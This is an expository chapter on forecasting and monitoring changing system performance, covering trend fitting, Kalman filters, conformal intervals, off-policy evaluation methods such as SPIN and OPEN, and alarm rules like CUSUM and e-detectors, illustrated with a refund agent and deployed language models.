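When a system's history is too short to show how its trend bends, the histories of similar systems may help. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied world records for completing video games quickly and record scores on machine-learning benchmarks. They assumed that successive improvements shrink as a power of the number of records so far. Their model gave each game or benchmark its own starting level but estimated the typical pattern from all of them together.

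For the benchmarks, they measured each improvement as a change in the log-odds of the error rate, which keeps the forecast error rate between 0 and 100%. The fitted power was about −0.57, which makes the tenth improvement roughly a quarter as large as the first. They then left out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it. Their main error measure fell from 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement to 16.9% for the power law. A model in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3%.

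The forecast of no improvement is a persistence forecast, but it was easy to beat here. Each test case was an improvement that had occurred, so a forecast of zero had to be wrong. The video game test was fairer because the model also had to predict when the next record would be broken. Over eight weeks, the model's error was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for a forecast of no change.

Pooling helped most when each game had few world records. With three records per game, the pooled model's error was 3.29%, compared with 3.54% for a power law fitted to each game alone. With thirty records per game, the separate fits were slightly better. A manager with eight weeks of data on one agent and longer histories for several similar agents could expect some benefit from pooling, as long as the agents deteriorate in similar ways. Erdil and Sevilla did not model breaks in a trend, because too few of their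 series contained one.

### Letting the trend change

A fitted line has the same slope throughout the record and for ever afterwards. A state-space model lets the slope move. It treats the true rate as a hidden state that changes from week to week, and treats each measured rate as a noisy observation of that state. In a simple version, with level m and slope v,

m(t) = m(t−1) + v(t−1)

v(t) = v(t−1) + a random change

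y(t) = m(t) + measurement noise

The Kalman filter estimates the level and the slope by repeating two steps. It first moves the level forward by the slope and increases the uncertainty. When the new rate comes in, it moves both estimates towards values that fit it better, by an amount that depends on how uncertain they were. *SpecKCast* (2026) notes that, if the model is right and the noise is normally distributed, no other forecast from the same data has a smaller mean squared error.

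Suppose the slope typically changes by half a point a week and the weekly rates have a standard error of 2.8 points. After week 7, the filter estimates a level of 11.8% and a slope of 1.6 points a week, so it predicts 13.4% for week 8. The actual rate is 16%. The filter raises the level to 14.6%, closing about half of the gap, and the slope to 1.9. It then forecasts 16.6% for week 9 and 22.3% for week 12, with standard errors of 2.6 and 5.5 points. If the slope could not change, the filter would give the least-squares line, and the standard error for week 12 would be 3.4 points.

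Extending only the last two points gives 19% for week 9, but the variance of that forecast is five times that of a single week's rate, compared with 0.6 times for the fitted line. The Kalman filter uses the whole record and still adapts to change. It can also handle gaps, because its uncertainty grows with the time between observations. *Kalman Filtering and Smoothing for Improving Precision in Horvitz–Thompson Estimation* (2026) applies a similar model to daily estimates of how common a disease is, a problem much like tracking a failure rate. If the forecaster removes the slope and lets the level drift randomly, the filter converges to exponential forgetting and forecasts no further rise.

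A Gaussian process replaces the equations with an assumption about how strongly the rates in any two weeks correlate. The forecaster chooses a covariance function, which usually falls as the weeks get further apart. Given the covariance K among the weeks in the record, the noise variance σ², and the covariances k between those weeks and the target week, the forecast is

mean + kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(Y − mean)

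This lets the curve take almost any smooth shape within the record. Beyond the record, the covariance function determines the forecast. Under a common choice of this function, values four weeks apart have a correlation of only 0.14, so the forecast for week 12 falls most of the way back to the average of 8.5%. That forecast is sensible if the agent's bad spells pass, but badly wrong if the agent is wearing out. A covariance function that includes a linear trend would continue the rise.

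Regression with break points allows for sudden changes. The forecaster fits separate levels or slopes before and after each possible break date, keeps the date that fits best, and adds a penalty for breaks to avoid mistaking noise for one. For the earlier record of six weeks at 2% followed by two at 14%, a straight line forecasts 12.7% for week 9 and 18% for week 12, while a regression with one jump forecasts 14% for both. On the steadily rising record, however, the same regression places a jump after week 5, where none occurred, and forecasts 13%, which is already below the latest rate.

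The best method therefore depends on how performance changes. A line does best over short distances when the trend is steady, because it has the fewest quantities to estimate. The Kalman filter does better when the trend persists but its speed varies. A Gaussian process helps when the rate moves smoothly around a usual level, and break points help when the manager knows which week the vendor replaced the model. None of these methods can predict a break that has not happened yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about trends in AI, where extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

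### Intervals around a fitted curve

Allowing for chance variation in the past eight weeks, the line's forecast of a 16% true failure rate in week 9 has a 95% interval of about 11% to 21%. The number of failures the manager will see in 100 requests is less certain, because next week's count will also vary by chance. She can expect between 7 and 25 failures.

Each of these intervals assumes that its curve is right. For the true rate in week 12, the line's interval is 14% to 28% and the logistic curve's is 17% to 50%. The line's interval excludes the logistic curve's best estimate, even though both curves fit the record. An interval calculated from a single curve leaves out the uncertainty about which curve to use, which may be the larger part of the total uncertainty when forecasting far ahead.

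The usual formulas also assume that the noise is normal and equally large throughout. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, wanted to avoid both assumptions when forecasting the performance of a decision rule. They used the wild bootstrap, which works as follows on the refund record:

1. Fit the line and record each week's residual, the gap between the line and the measured rate. In week 8 the gap is 1.7 points.
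2. Toss a coin for each week and reverse the sign of its residual on tails.
3. Add these residuals back to the line to make an artificial record, refit the line and make a new forecast.
4. Divide the difference between the new forecast and the original by the new forecast's estimated standard error.
5. Repeat many times, and use the spread of these ratios to set the interval around the original forecast.

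Reversing the sign doesn't change the size of each week's noise, so noisy weeks stay noisy in the artificial records. Other versions of the bootstrap lose this pattern or rely on a false assumption. According to the paper's supplement, *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs (Supplementary Material)*, shuffling residuals between weeks assumes that every week is equally noisy, and resampling blocks of weeks assumes that the process is stationary.

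Chandak and colleagues prove that the interval reaches its stated coverage as the number of episodes grows without limit, if the noise is independent and the basis can describe the trend. There is no such guarantee for a finite record or across a jump. Eight weekly rates are too few. The residuals in this invented record are so small that the bootstrap forecasts for week 9 vary by only about 1 point, although chance in the underlying trials should make them vary by 2.5. The manager would do better to apply the method to the 800 individual outcomes, whose residuals include all of that chance variation.

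### Intervals that adjust after a miss

Conformal prediction builds intervals from a forecaster's past errors without assuming that the fitted curve is right. If 90% of recent forecasts were within 5 points of the outcome, the next interval is the forecast plus or minus 5 points. When the data are exchangeable, such intervals cover the outcome about 90% of the time, even if the forecasts are poor. If performance is changing, past errors may be smaller than future ones.

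Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, adjusts the intervals as it goes. Let α be the share of misses the forecaster will accept, such as 0.1, and let α(t) be the setting she uses at time t, with lower settings giving wider intervals. After each outcome she updates it by

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the values Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

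They prove that the share of misses over T forecasts differs from α by at most

(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(γT)

This holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen to defeat the method. When the setting falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, and when it rises above 1, the interval is empty and must miss. The setting therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since it moves by γ(α − miss) after each outcome, the total number of misses can't be far from its target.

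With those values the bound is 181/T, so guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of 10% takes about 18,100 forecasts, or almost 350 years of weekly forecasts. A larger γ reduces the number needed but makes the intervals fluctuate more. The method is better suited to a system that produces forecasts for every request than to the manager's weekly report.

The guarantee also applies only to the long-run average. After a break, the setting could need 23 consecutive misses to fall from 0.1 to below 0, and the guarantee would still hold, though in practice the intervals may widen enough to end the misses sooner. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks and found that its coverage, averaged over two-year periods, stayed near 90%. Intervals with a fixed setting failed badly on some of the stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But a two-year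 average can hide two weeks of poor coverage, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) argues that most such methods are slow to recover after a shift.

A stricter long-run guarantee can make intervals less accurate even when performance is stable. Perfect 90% intervals would produce about 1,000 misses in 10,000 forecasts, with a standard deviation of 30. A method that must keep the total closer to 1,000 than that has to widen or narrow its intervals to offset earlier chance deviations. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show how strict the guarantee can be before this reduces accuracy. Suppose the miss rate after T forecasts must be within a constant times T^(−β) of its target on every possible sequence. If β is at most ½, a method can meet this requirement and still match ordinary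 conformal prediction on stable data, up to a constant factor. If β is larger, its coverage at individual moments must be less accurate. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step has β = 1, the strictest case, so its intervals keep fluctuating even if the system never changes. They propose using ordinary conformal intervals and overriding them only when the running total of misses is about to break the limit.

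## Simulation experiments on forecasting changing systems

The refund agent pays most claims at once and asks for a receipt for the rest. If the manager wants it to ask for receipts more often, she has to forecast the results of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that she has hardly tried, using trials of the current one. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards which actions to take, call this off-policy evaluation. It is harder when performance is changing, because she has to estimate both how well the new policy would have done in the past and how its performance will change.

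A person who forecasts how a new policy will perform can check the forecast only by switching to that policy, and then cannot see how the old policy would have done. Researchers therefore test their forecasting methods in simulations, where they can run both policies.

### Using one policy's record to evaluate another

Importance sampling reweights the recorded outcomes to correct for the difference between the policies. Each outcome's weight is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the agent has handled 100 requests, choosing at random with the probabilities below.

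| Action | Requests | Failures | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 80 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Ask for a receipt | 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |

The old policy failed on 9% of requests, and the estimate for the new one is 7%. This estimate depends heavily on a single failure after a receipt request, which accounts for 3 of the 7 percentage points. Without that failure the estimate would be 4%, and with a second one like it, 10%. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of trials divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By this rule, the 100 reweighted trials are about as informative as 50 trials of the new policy.

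The method works only if the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take. If the agent had never asked for a receipt, no weight could make up for the missing outcomes. The manager also needs to know how likely the agent was to take each action at the time, given what it knew about the request. Chandak and colleagues warn that estimating these probabilities from the record can bias the result.

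In reinforcement learning, a trial is usually an episode, such as a day of treating a patient, which can contain many decisions. An episode's weight is the product of the weights of its decisions. With the weights above, an episode of ten receipt requests would have a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and an episode of ten immediate payments about 0.001. The estimate is still right on average, but a few rare episodes can dominate it. Weighting each reward only by the decisions made up to that point reduces the noise somewhat.

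### Choosing the policy with the best forecast

Chandak and colleagues combined importance sampling with curve fitting in a method they call Prognosticator:

1. Estimate what a candidate policy would have earned in each past episode.
2. Fit a curve to those estimates over time.
3. Extend the curve over the next few episodes and take the average forecast.
4. Adjust the policy to raise that average, and repeat from step 1.
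5. Run the resulting policy for a few episodes, add them to the record and start again.

The forecaster doesn't need a model of the patient's body or the customer's tastes, because she forecasts only one number per episode. But the search can favour a policy that has done worse than its rival in every past episode. The invented scores below show how this happens when the curve is a straight line.

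| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Forecast for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Policy B | 45 | 51 | 57 | 63 | 69 | 57 | 75 |
| Weight in the forecast | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | | |

Policy B wins because it is improving. The oldest episodes have negative weights, as in the line fitted to the refund record, so the search favours policies that did badly long ago and well recently. This is sensible when the trend is real, but the search also favours policies whose early estimates are low only because of noise.

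Importance sampling often estimates a candidate's earnings in an old episode as close to zero, whatever it would really have earned, because the candidate would almost never have taken the actions in that episode. A second version of Prognosticator gives these episodes little influence on the curve instead of counting them as near-zero results. This introduces some bias but makes the forecasts less noisy.

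Chandak and colleagues tested both versions in three environments. In the first, a program recommends one of five products to a user whose interests rise and fall in seasonal cycles. In the second, it has up to 15 steps to reach a goal that keeps moving. The third is an FDA-approved simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the program sets insulin doses for a virtual patient whose body moves back and forth between two known states. One rival method learned only from the newest episodes, and another looked for the policy with the best results over the whole record.

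When nothing changed, the competing method that used the whole record did best on the recommendation and moving-goal tasks. As change became faster, the performance of both competing methods fell quickly, while Prognosticator's fell less. In the diabetes simulator, only the second version of Prognosticator did well at all speeds. The first version did about as well as the method that used the whole record. Insulin doses can take any value in a range, which makes the importance weights noisier.

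These were the best results from 2,000 combinations of settings for each method. An operator with one record can't test 2,000 combinations on future trials before choosing one. Prognosticator was particularly sensitive to how randomly its policy was set to act. Too much randomness slows adaptation. With too little, the program stops trying some options and can't detect when they improve, and its later importance weights become noisier. In their next study, Chandak and colleagues averaged over 1,000 combinations instead, because the best result shows an algorithm's potential rather than its likely performance.

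### Changing policy only when the evidence is strong

A search through many policies for the best forecast also tends to find one that was lucky in the record. That may be tolerable for product recommendations, but not for replacing a doctor's insulin prescription. The next method, SPIN, starts from a policy known to be safe and changes it only when a replacement passes a test. The aim is

Pr(future performance of the chosen policy ≥ future performance of the safe policy) ≥ 1 − α

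where α is the accepted risk of a change for the worse, such as 5%.

SPIN divides the record into two parts. It uses one part to search for the policy whose future performance has the highest lower confidence bound, and the other to test that candidate against the safe policy. It forecasts the performance of both, since the safe policy's performance may be changing too. SPIN computes the bounds with the wild bootstrap and switches only if the candidate's lower bound is above the safe policy's upper bound. Suppose the manager's current policy has a forecast success rate of 84% with an upper bound of 88%, and a candidate has a forecast of 91% with a lower bound of 86%. She would keep the current policy because 86% is below 88%, even though the candidate's forecast is seven points higher.

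The guarantee needs an assumption about how performance changes. It isn't enough that the world changes only a little between episodes. Let γ be the discount factor, which makes each later reward count slightly less, and let R be the largest possible reward per step. If the probabilities of what follows an action shift by at most ε between episodes, and average rewards by at most ε′, a policy's performance can still change in one episode by as much as

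γRε/(1 − γ)² + ε′/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, total reward can't exceed 100, but a shift of ε = 0.001 alone allows it to change by as much as 9.9. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume directly that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve that the chosen basis functions can describe.

They tested SPIN on product recommendation and diabetes treatment, starting each time from a policy that was nearly optimal before the changes began. The table below gives results for the recommendation task. Each percentage is how often the method chose a policy worse than the safe one, for which the target was 5%, and the figure in brackets is the average improvement over the safe policy.

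| Method | No change | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend and safety test (SPIN) | 0.0% (0.62) | 4.7% (0.28) | 6.4% (0.21) | 6.6% (0.18) |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0% (0.85) | 19.8% (0.12) | 15.3% (0.07) | 11.9% (0.07) |
| Trend without a safety test | 9.4% (0.73) | 37.6% (0.22) | 40.2% (0.16) | 38.6% (0.19) |

Whenever performance changed, forecasting the trend without testing the result was the most dangerous option, and its improvement was little or no larger than SPIN's. When performance didn't change, SPIN's caution led to a smaller improvement than that of the test that assumed no change.

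That simpler test failed most often at the slowest nonzero speed. Faster change made its performance estimates more variable and its intervals wider, which left too little evidence to switch, so the test kept the safe policy more often. With slow change, the intervals were narrow but in the wrong place. Chandak and colleagues conclude that slow change can be more deceptive than fast change. Errors can't keep rising all the way down to zero speed, since the test made none when nothing changed, so the worst speed in this experiment must lie between 0 and 2.

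SPIN's violation rate slightly exceeded its 5% target at the two faster speeds. The bootstrap's guarantee does not cover finite records, and SPIN reuses test data in later tests, which makes them less independent than the theory requires. Using 75% of the record for the search and 25% for the test reduced the highest violation rate to 5.4%, but the improvements were smaller because having so little test data made the test harder to pass.

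In the diabetes simulator, performance need not follow the assumed type of curve. SPIN still kept its violation rate near 5%, and it improved treatment about as much as the test that assumed no change. That test sometimes found better policies than SPIN did, but it also adopted harmful ones, which cancelled out the advantage.

Neither result shows how often real systems change smoothly enough. A conference reviewer of Chandak and colleagues' paper raised this doubt. In a later summary of the work, Chandak and colleagues say SPIN may be unsuitable for abrupt changes and ask whether standard tests of fit could warn users when the smoothness assumption is false.

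### When the system's own actions cause the change

Prognosticator and SPIN both assume that change comes from outside the system, not from its own actions. So their forecasts would mislead the owner of the robot that wears out its motors by running instead of walking. Suppose the robot has run on 20% of past days, each run lowers all later rewards by 2%, and the owner wants it to run on 80% of days.

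Importance sampling can estimate what the new policy would have earned on each past day. But those estimates decline at the rate the old policy caused, about 0.4% a day. Extending that trend for 50 days predicts a loss of about 18%. If the robot ran on 80% of days, the decline would be 1.6% a day and the loss about 55%.

Chandak and colleagues' third method, OPEN, corrects for this by using importance sampling a second time. Each change from one day to the next gets a weight that depends on what the robot did on the first of the two days. The weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4 if it ran and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 if it walked. Rewards keep 98% of their value after a run and all of it after a walk, so the reweighted average is

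0.2 × 4 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.984

This is the correct daily factor for the new policy. The unweighted average is 0.996, the factor for the old one.

In practice the forecaster sees only noisy estimates of performance, and when she uses one day's estimate to predict the next, the noise also makes the daily factor look too small. If S is the average squared performance and V is the variance of the noise, ordinary least squares on a long record estimates the factor as its true value times S/(S + V). When V equals S, it estimates a true factor of 0.984 as 0.492 and predicts that the robot's performance will roughly halve every day.

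OPEN avoids this with two regressions. It first predicts each day's performance from earlier estimates, which are unrelated to the new day's noise. It then uses these smoother predictions in place of the raw estimates to learn how performance changes. Economists call the earlier estimates instrumental variables. If they are only weakly related to current performance, the result can still be very noisy.

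Chandak and colleagues compared the methods in four environments.

| Environment | What changes | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Toy robot | Running lowers later rewards | Own actions |
| Mountain car, a standard hill-climbing task | The engine weakens in proportion to the car's average speed | Own actions |
| Diabetes treatment | The patient's body moves between two states | Outside |
| Air ambulances | Urgent calls become more and less frequent, and ambulances slow down with use | Both |

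The researchers gave each method 2,000 episodes from one policy and used it to forecast another policy's performance over the next 200. They repeated this 30 times for each speed of change. They compared OPEN with a weighted average of the whole record, the same average over the last 400 episodes, and the less noisy version of Prognosticator.

The whole-record average worked well when performance was stable, but its bias grew with the speed of change. Prognosticator followed the changes better, and OPEN was often significantly more accurate than either. When change was fast, though, OPEN's forecasts could vary enough to raise its squared error.

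OPEN also beat Prognosticator in the diabetes simulator. The program's actions there had no effect on the patient's underlying changes, so OPEN's second use of importance sampling can't explain the result. Chandak and colleagues attribute it to how the methods extend a trend. Prognosticator's sines and cosines missed the trend when there were too few and extrapolated badly when there were too many, whereas OPEN predicted each episode from the ones before it.

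An operator who plans to keep the same policy doesn't need the correction. Every importance weight is then 1, and the record already reflects the wear that the policy causes. She can forecast the decline without knowing how much of it the system's own actions cause. She needs to know the cause when she considers a different policy, such as making the robot walk to reduce wear on its motors.

OPEN gives a single forecast without a confidence interval, and Chandak and colleagues say that using it in this form where safety matters would be irresponsible. SPIN gives intervals, but only for change that comes from outside. Neither method would let a hospital reliably bound the effects of a treatment that gradually changes how patients respond to it.

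### What the experimenters built into their worlds

Simulation lets researchers measure a system's true expected future performance, which operators cannot do. In the OPEN study, researchers copied each environment at the end of the record, ran the new policy in the copies and averaged the results over 30 possible futures. They could also vary the speed of change alone. Because nothing else differed between speeds in the recommendation task, the failure of a safety test that ignores change is clear evidence of a fault in that test.

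The successes are harder to transfer to real systems because the experimenters chose changes that suited forecasting. The user's interests followed regular cycles, and the virtual patient moved back and forth between two states. Sines and cosines are a natural choice for describing such patterns. Forecasting would have been harder if the user's interests had changed once and never changed back.

The records were also unusually favorable for estimation. In three of the four OPEN environments, the policy that produced the record was an equal mixture of the new policy and random actions. No action could therefore be more than twice as likely under the new policy as under the old one, so the weight of a single decision never exceeded 2. Records from an existing hospital protocol would not guarantee this limit. The 2,000 episodes of diabetes treatment also amount to about five and a half years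 of daily data on one patient. Chandak and colleagues advise caution in quoting the SPIN results, because the simulated changes may not resemble those in the physical world.

A forecaster can predict even abrupt seasonal changes by looking far enough back. In the refund agent's seasonal history, the weekly failure rates are 2, 2, 2, 14, 2, 2, 2 and 14%. Either 2% or 14% can follow a week at 2%, so the forecaster needs more than the latest week. The last three weeks are enough, because 14% always follows three weeks in a row at 2%. A method that learns from past changes can therefore predict a jump that is part of a repeating pattern, but not the first jump of its kind.

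### A motor that wears without showing it

Prognosticator, SPIN and OPEN all assume that past performance contains information about how performance will change. OPEN makes the most explicit assumption, which is that once a forecaster knows a policy's latest performance, or its last several, knowing more about the state of the world would not change the forecast of its next performance.

Chandak and colleagues give a counterexample in which an industrial motor wears down with no visible effect until it breaks and performance collapses. Suppose it breaks after 1,000 days. Its record is perfect both on day 10, with 990 good days left, and on day 999, with one left. An average, a persistence forecast, a fitted line and OPEN would all predict perfect performance on both days. SPIN's bootstrap would give an interval of zero width, because a perfect record leaves no residuals to reverse. Software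 can fail in the same way, as when a refund agent that saves a copy of every claim works normally until its disk is full.

A record that included earlier breakdowns would help. If the operator had replaced several motors and each had lasted 1,000 days, the operator could predict the next breakdown from the date of the last one. But a forecasting method would have to look back at least 1,000 days to do this, and OPEN looked back only 400 episodes in the main experiments.

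The operator could instead measure the wear itself, for example from the motor's vibration. Chandak and colleagues considered basing forecasts on hidden quantities such as friction, and found that this requires assuming the forecaster knows both how the quantity will change and how it affects performance. Before the first breakdown, the operator could tell from vibration readings that the motor is wearing, but she would still need an engineer's knowledge or records from similar motors to judge how much wear it can take.

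## Detecting a decline early: alarm rules and their tests

An operator who keeps recording trials, or readings such as a motor's vibration, has to decide when a bad stretch is a reason to act. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats a deployed language model like a factory process under quality control. The operator scores each interaction, for example by whether the answer was correct, combines the scores so far into a running statistic, and raises an alarm the first time the statistic passes a threshold. The operator might then recalibrate the system, send cases to human reviewers or switch off a feature.

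### False alarms and detection delay

Suppose the refund agent has been failing on 10% of requests and the rate jumps to 20%. The simplest rule counts the failures in 100 requests each week and raises an alarm when the count reaches a fixed number.

| Alarm at | Average time between false alarms at 10% | Average delay at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 failures | 25 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| 20 failures | 500 weeks | 1.9 weeks |

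The higher threshold makes false alarms twenty times rarer, but the extra delay leads to about seven more failed refunds each time the rate jumps. The manager should prefer the lower threshold only if jumps are common enough that avoiding those failures is worth a false alarm every six months.

*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines the average run length, or average time between false alarms, as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time from a change to the alarm, and statisticians usually report its average for a change that comes at the worst possible moment. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), Gary Lorden was the first to study this worst case, in 1971. He set a minimum average run length and looked for the rule with the shortest worst-case delay.

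### The cumulative-sum rule

A weekly count ignores how close earlier weeks came to the threshold. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward from trial to trial. Each outcome adds the logarithm of its probability under the new rate divided by its probability under the old one:

failure: ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.69

success: ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.12

The manager keeps a running sum and resets it to zero whenever it would fall below zero, so a long good record cannot offset later failures. About six successes cancel one failure. At a failure rate of 10% the sum tends to fall and stays close to zero. At 20% it rises by an average of

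0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044 per trial

She raises an alarm when the sum reaches 6.9. Ten failures in a row or 24 failures in 100 trials would be enough.

*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that with a threshold of h, the average run length is at least e^h. A threshold of 6.9 therefore gives at most about one false alarm per 1,000 trials on average, since e^6.9 is about 1,000. The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates, which measures how much evidence one trial gives on average that the rate has changed. Here the divergence is 0.0444, so the delay is roughly 6.9/0.0444, or 156 trials, which is about a week and a half. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes that CUSUM solves Lorden's problem exactly, so no rule with the same run length has a shorter worst-case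 delay.

In this example, the bound greatly overstates how often false alarms occur. With a threshold of 6.9, they would come more than 30,000 trials apart on average. A threshold of about 3.4 gives an average of one false alarm per 1,000 trials and shortens the delay to about 60 trials. The manager could find that threshold by simulating an agent that fails 10% of the time, but she would have to be sure that 10% is the right rate.

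Small changes take far longer to detect than large ones. The table below uses a threshold of 6.9 throughout, with the two increments set for each row's new rate.

| Failure rate rises from 10% to | Evidence per trial | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.0021 | 3,300 trials |
| 15% | 0.012 | 560 trials |
| 20% | 0.044 | 156 trials |
| 30% | 0.154 | 45 trials |

The manager must also choose the new rate in advance. If she sets the increments for 20% but the true rate rises only to 14%, the sum still tends to fall, so an alarm will come only by chance.

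A signal that carries more information than success or failure can greatly shorten the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect when a language model starts to make things up. The monitor takes 33 measurements for each token, the word or piece of a word the model produces at each step. If the measurements are normally distributed, each token supplies about 3.5 units of evidence, roughly 80 times as much as one refund request. The theoretical minimum delay is then little more than one token.

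### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A manager who runs an ordinary 5% significance test on each week's requests has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten weeks if nothing changes. Researchers make a related mistake when they collect data until a result becomes significant. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. The paper describes tests that remain valid however often the data are checked, and explains them in terms of betting.

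Imagine a sceptic who doubts the claim that the agent fails on at most 10% of requests. She starts with $1 and bets all her money on every trial. A failure doubles her money, and a success leaves her with 8/9 of it. If the failure rate is 10%, the bet is fair:

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

If the rate is lower, she loses money on average. Either way, by Ville's inequality, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, 2023). If she raises an alarm when her wealth reaches $20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if she checks her wealth after every trial forever. If the true rate is 20% from the start, she needs about 70 trials to reach $20.

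Her wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the claim is true. This guarantee holds as long as the chance that the next request fails, given everything that has happened so far, is never above 10%. The trials don't have to be independent or equally difficult.

This test can be slow to detect a late decline because the sceptic loses money while the agent works well. After 1,000 trials at 10% she would typically have about $10⁻¹⁶ left. If the rate then rose to 20%, she would need about 900 more trials to reach $20. CUSUM avoids this because it in effect tops up her wealth to $1 whenever it falls lower. Its sum is the logarithm of this topped-up wealth, since the factors 2 and 8/9 are the exponentials of 0.69 and −0.12. The 5% lifetime guarantee no longer holds, because each top-up gives her another chance to become rich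 by luck. Only the guarantee on the average run length remains, and a monitor that runs for long enough will give a false alarm.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extend this idea to other e-processes. An e-detector starts a new e-process at every trial and combines them, either by adding them up or by keeping the largest. Raising an alarm when the combined value reaches 1/α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α, without any simulation of normal behaviour. They tested an e-detector on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018, to detect when the average margin rose from −1 or below to above +1. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, LeBron James's first after his return to the team.

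E-detectors also help when the new failure rate is unknown. The manager can divide the sceptic's stake equally among four bets, designed for new rates of 12%, 15%, 20% and 30%. If the true rate is 20%, three quarters of the stake is mostly wasted, but making up the factor of four delays the alarm by only about 31 trials. The delay is worthwhile because the alarm can also respond to other increases, such as a rise to 14%.

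### A few human labels and many machine labels

These delays are measured in trials whose outcomes someone has checked. If a reviewer checks one refund request in 16, a delay of 156 checked trials is about 2,500 requests. A second language model could grade the rest, but its mistakes would bias the measured failure rate.

Prediction-powered risk monitoring uses the human labels to correct the machine's bias. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe the method. Suppose the machine grader marks 12% of 1,500 unchecked refunds as failures. On another 100 refunds the reviewer finds 10% failures, while the machine marks 13%. The machine is 3 points too high where the manager can check it, so she estimates

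12% + (10% − 13%) = 9%

This estimate is right on average, however bad the machine grader is. If the machine usually agrees with the reviewer, the estimate is also less noisy than one based on the reviewer's labels alone. The method can learn from past data how much weight to give the machine labels, which limits their influence when they are poor.

The monitor tracks the average failure rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on that average exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance. The bounds hold simultaneously at all times, so the manager can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance in most of their experiments, which is lenient for a system that would be expensive to shut down.

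Their language-model experiment monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, as it answered questions from several standard benchmarks. Each time step supplied one question with a true label and 15 without. From step 200 the researchers added harder questions, chosen because a larger model had got them wrong. The average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280. Prediction-powered monitoring raised the alarm at about step 500, and a monitor using only the true labels raised it at about step 530.

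Machine labels therefore shortened the 250-step delay by about 30 steps. The benefit depended on the grader. With full weight on the machine labels, the average alarm came at step 461 with the strongest grader, GPT-4.1, and at step 528 with the weakest, which was almost no improvement. Learning the weight made these alarms earlier, at steps 450 and 509. A poor grader can slow detection because the correction widens the range of possible estimates, which the bounds have to allow for.

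Much of the remaining delay comes from averaging over the whole deployment. If the refund agent fails on 10% of requests for 1,000 steps and then on 20%, the average since deployment takes another 1,000 steps to reach 15%. Zhang and colleagues chose this average because they wanted to detect lasting deterioration. A manager who fears a sudden rise in failures after a long good record would do better with a statistic that resets, like CUSUM.

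### Raising an alarm from a forecast

All these rules raise an alarm only after the rate has risen and failures have accumulated. A manager can get an early warning by raising an alarm when a fitted curve's forecast crosses a limit. On the refund record that rises from 4% to 16% over eight weeks, the logistic curve reaches a 20% limit in about week 10 and the straight line in about week 12. A manager who needs four weeks to arrange a replacement could raise an alarm whenever the forecast for four weeks ahead is above 20%.

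| Data up to | Measured rate that week | Line, four weeks ahead | Logistic curve, four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 6 | 10% | 14% | 19% |
| Week 7 | 13% | 17% | 24% |
| Week 8 | 16% | 21% | 30% |

The alarm goes off after week 7 with the logistic curve and after week 8 with the line. The measured rate is still below the limit both times, but if the logistic curve is right, neither alarm leaves her the full four weeks.

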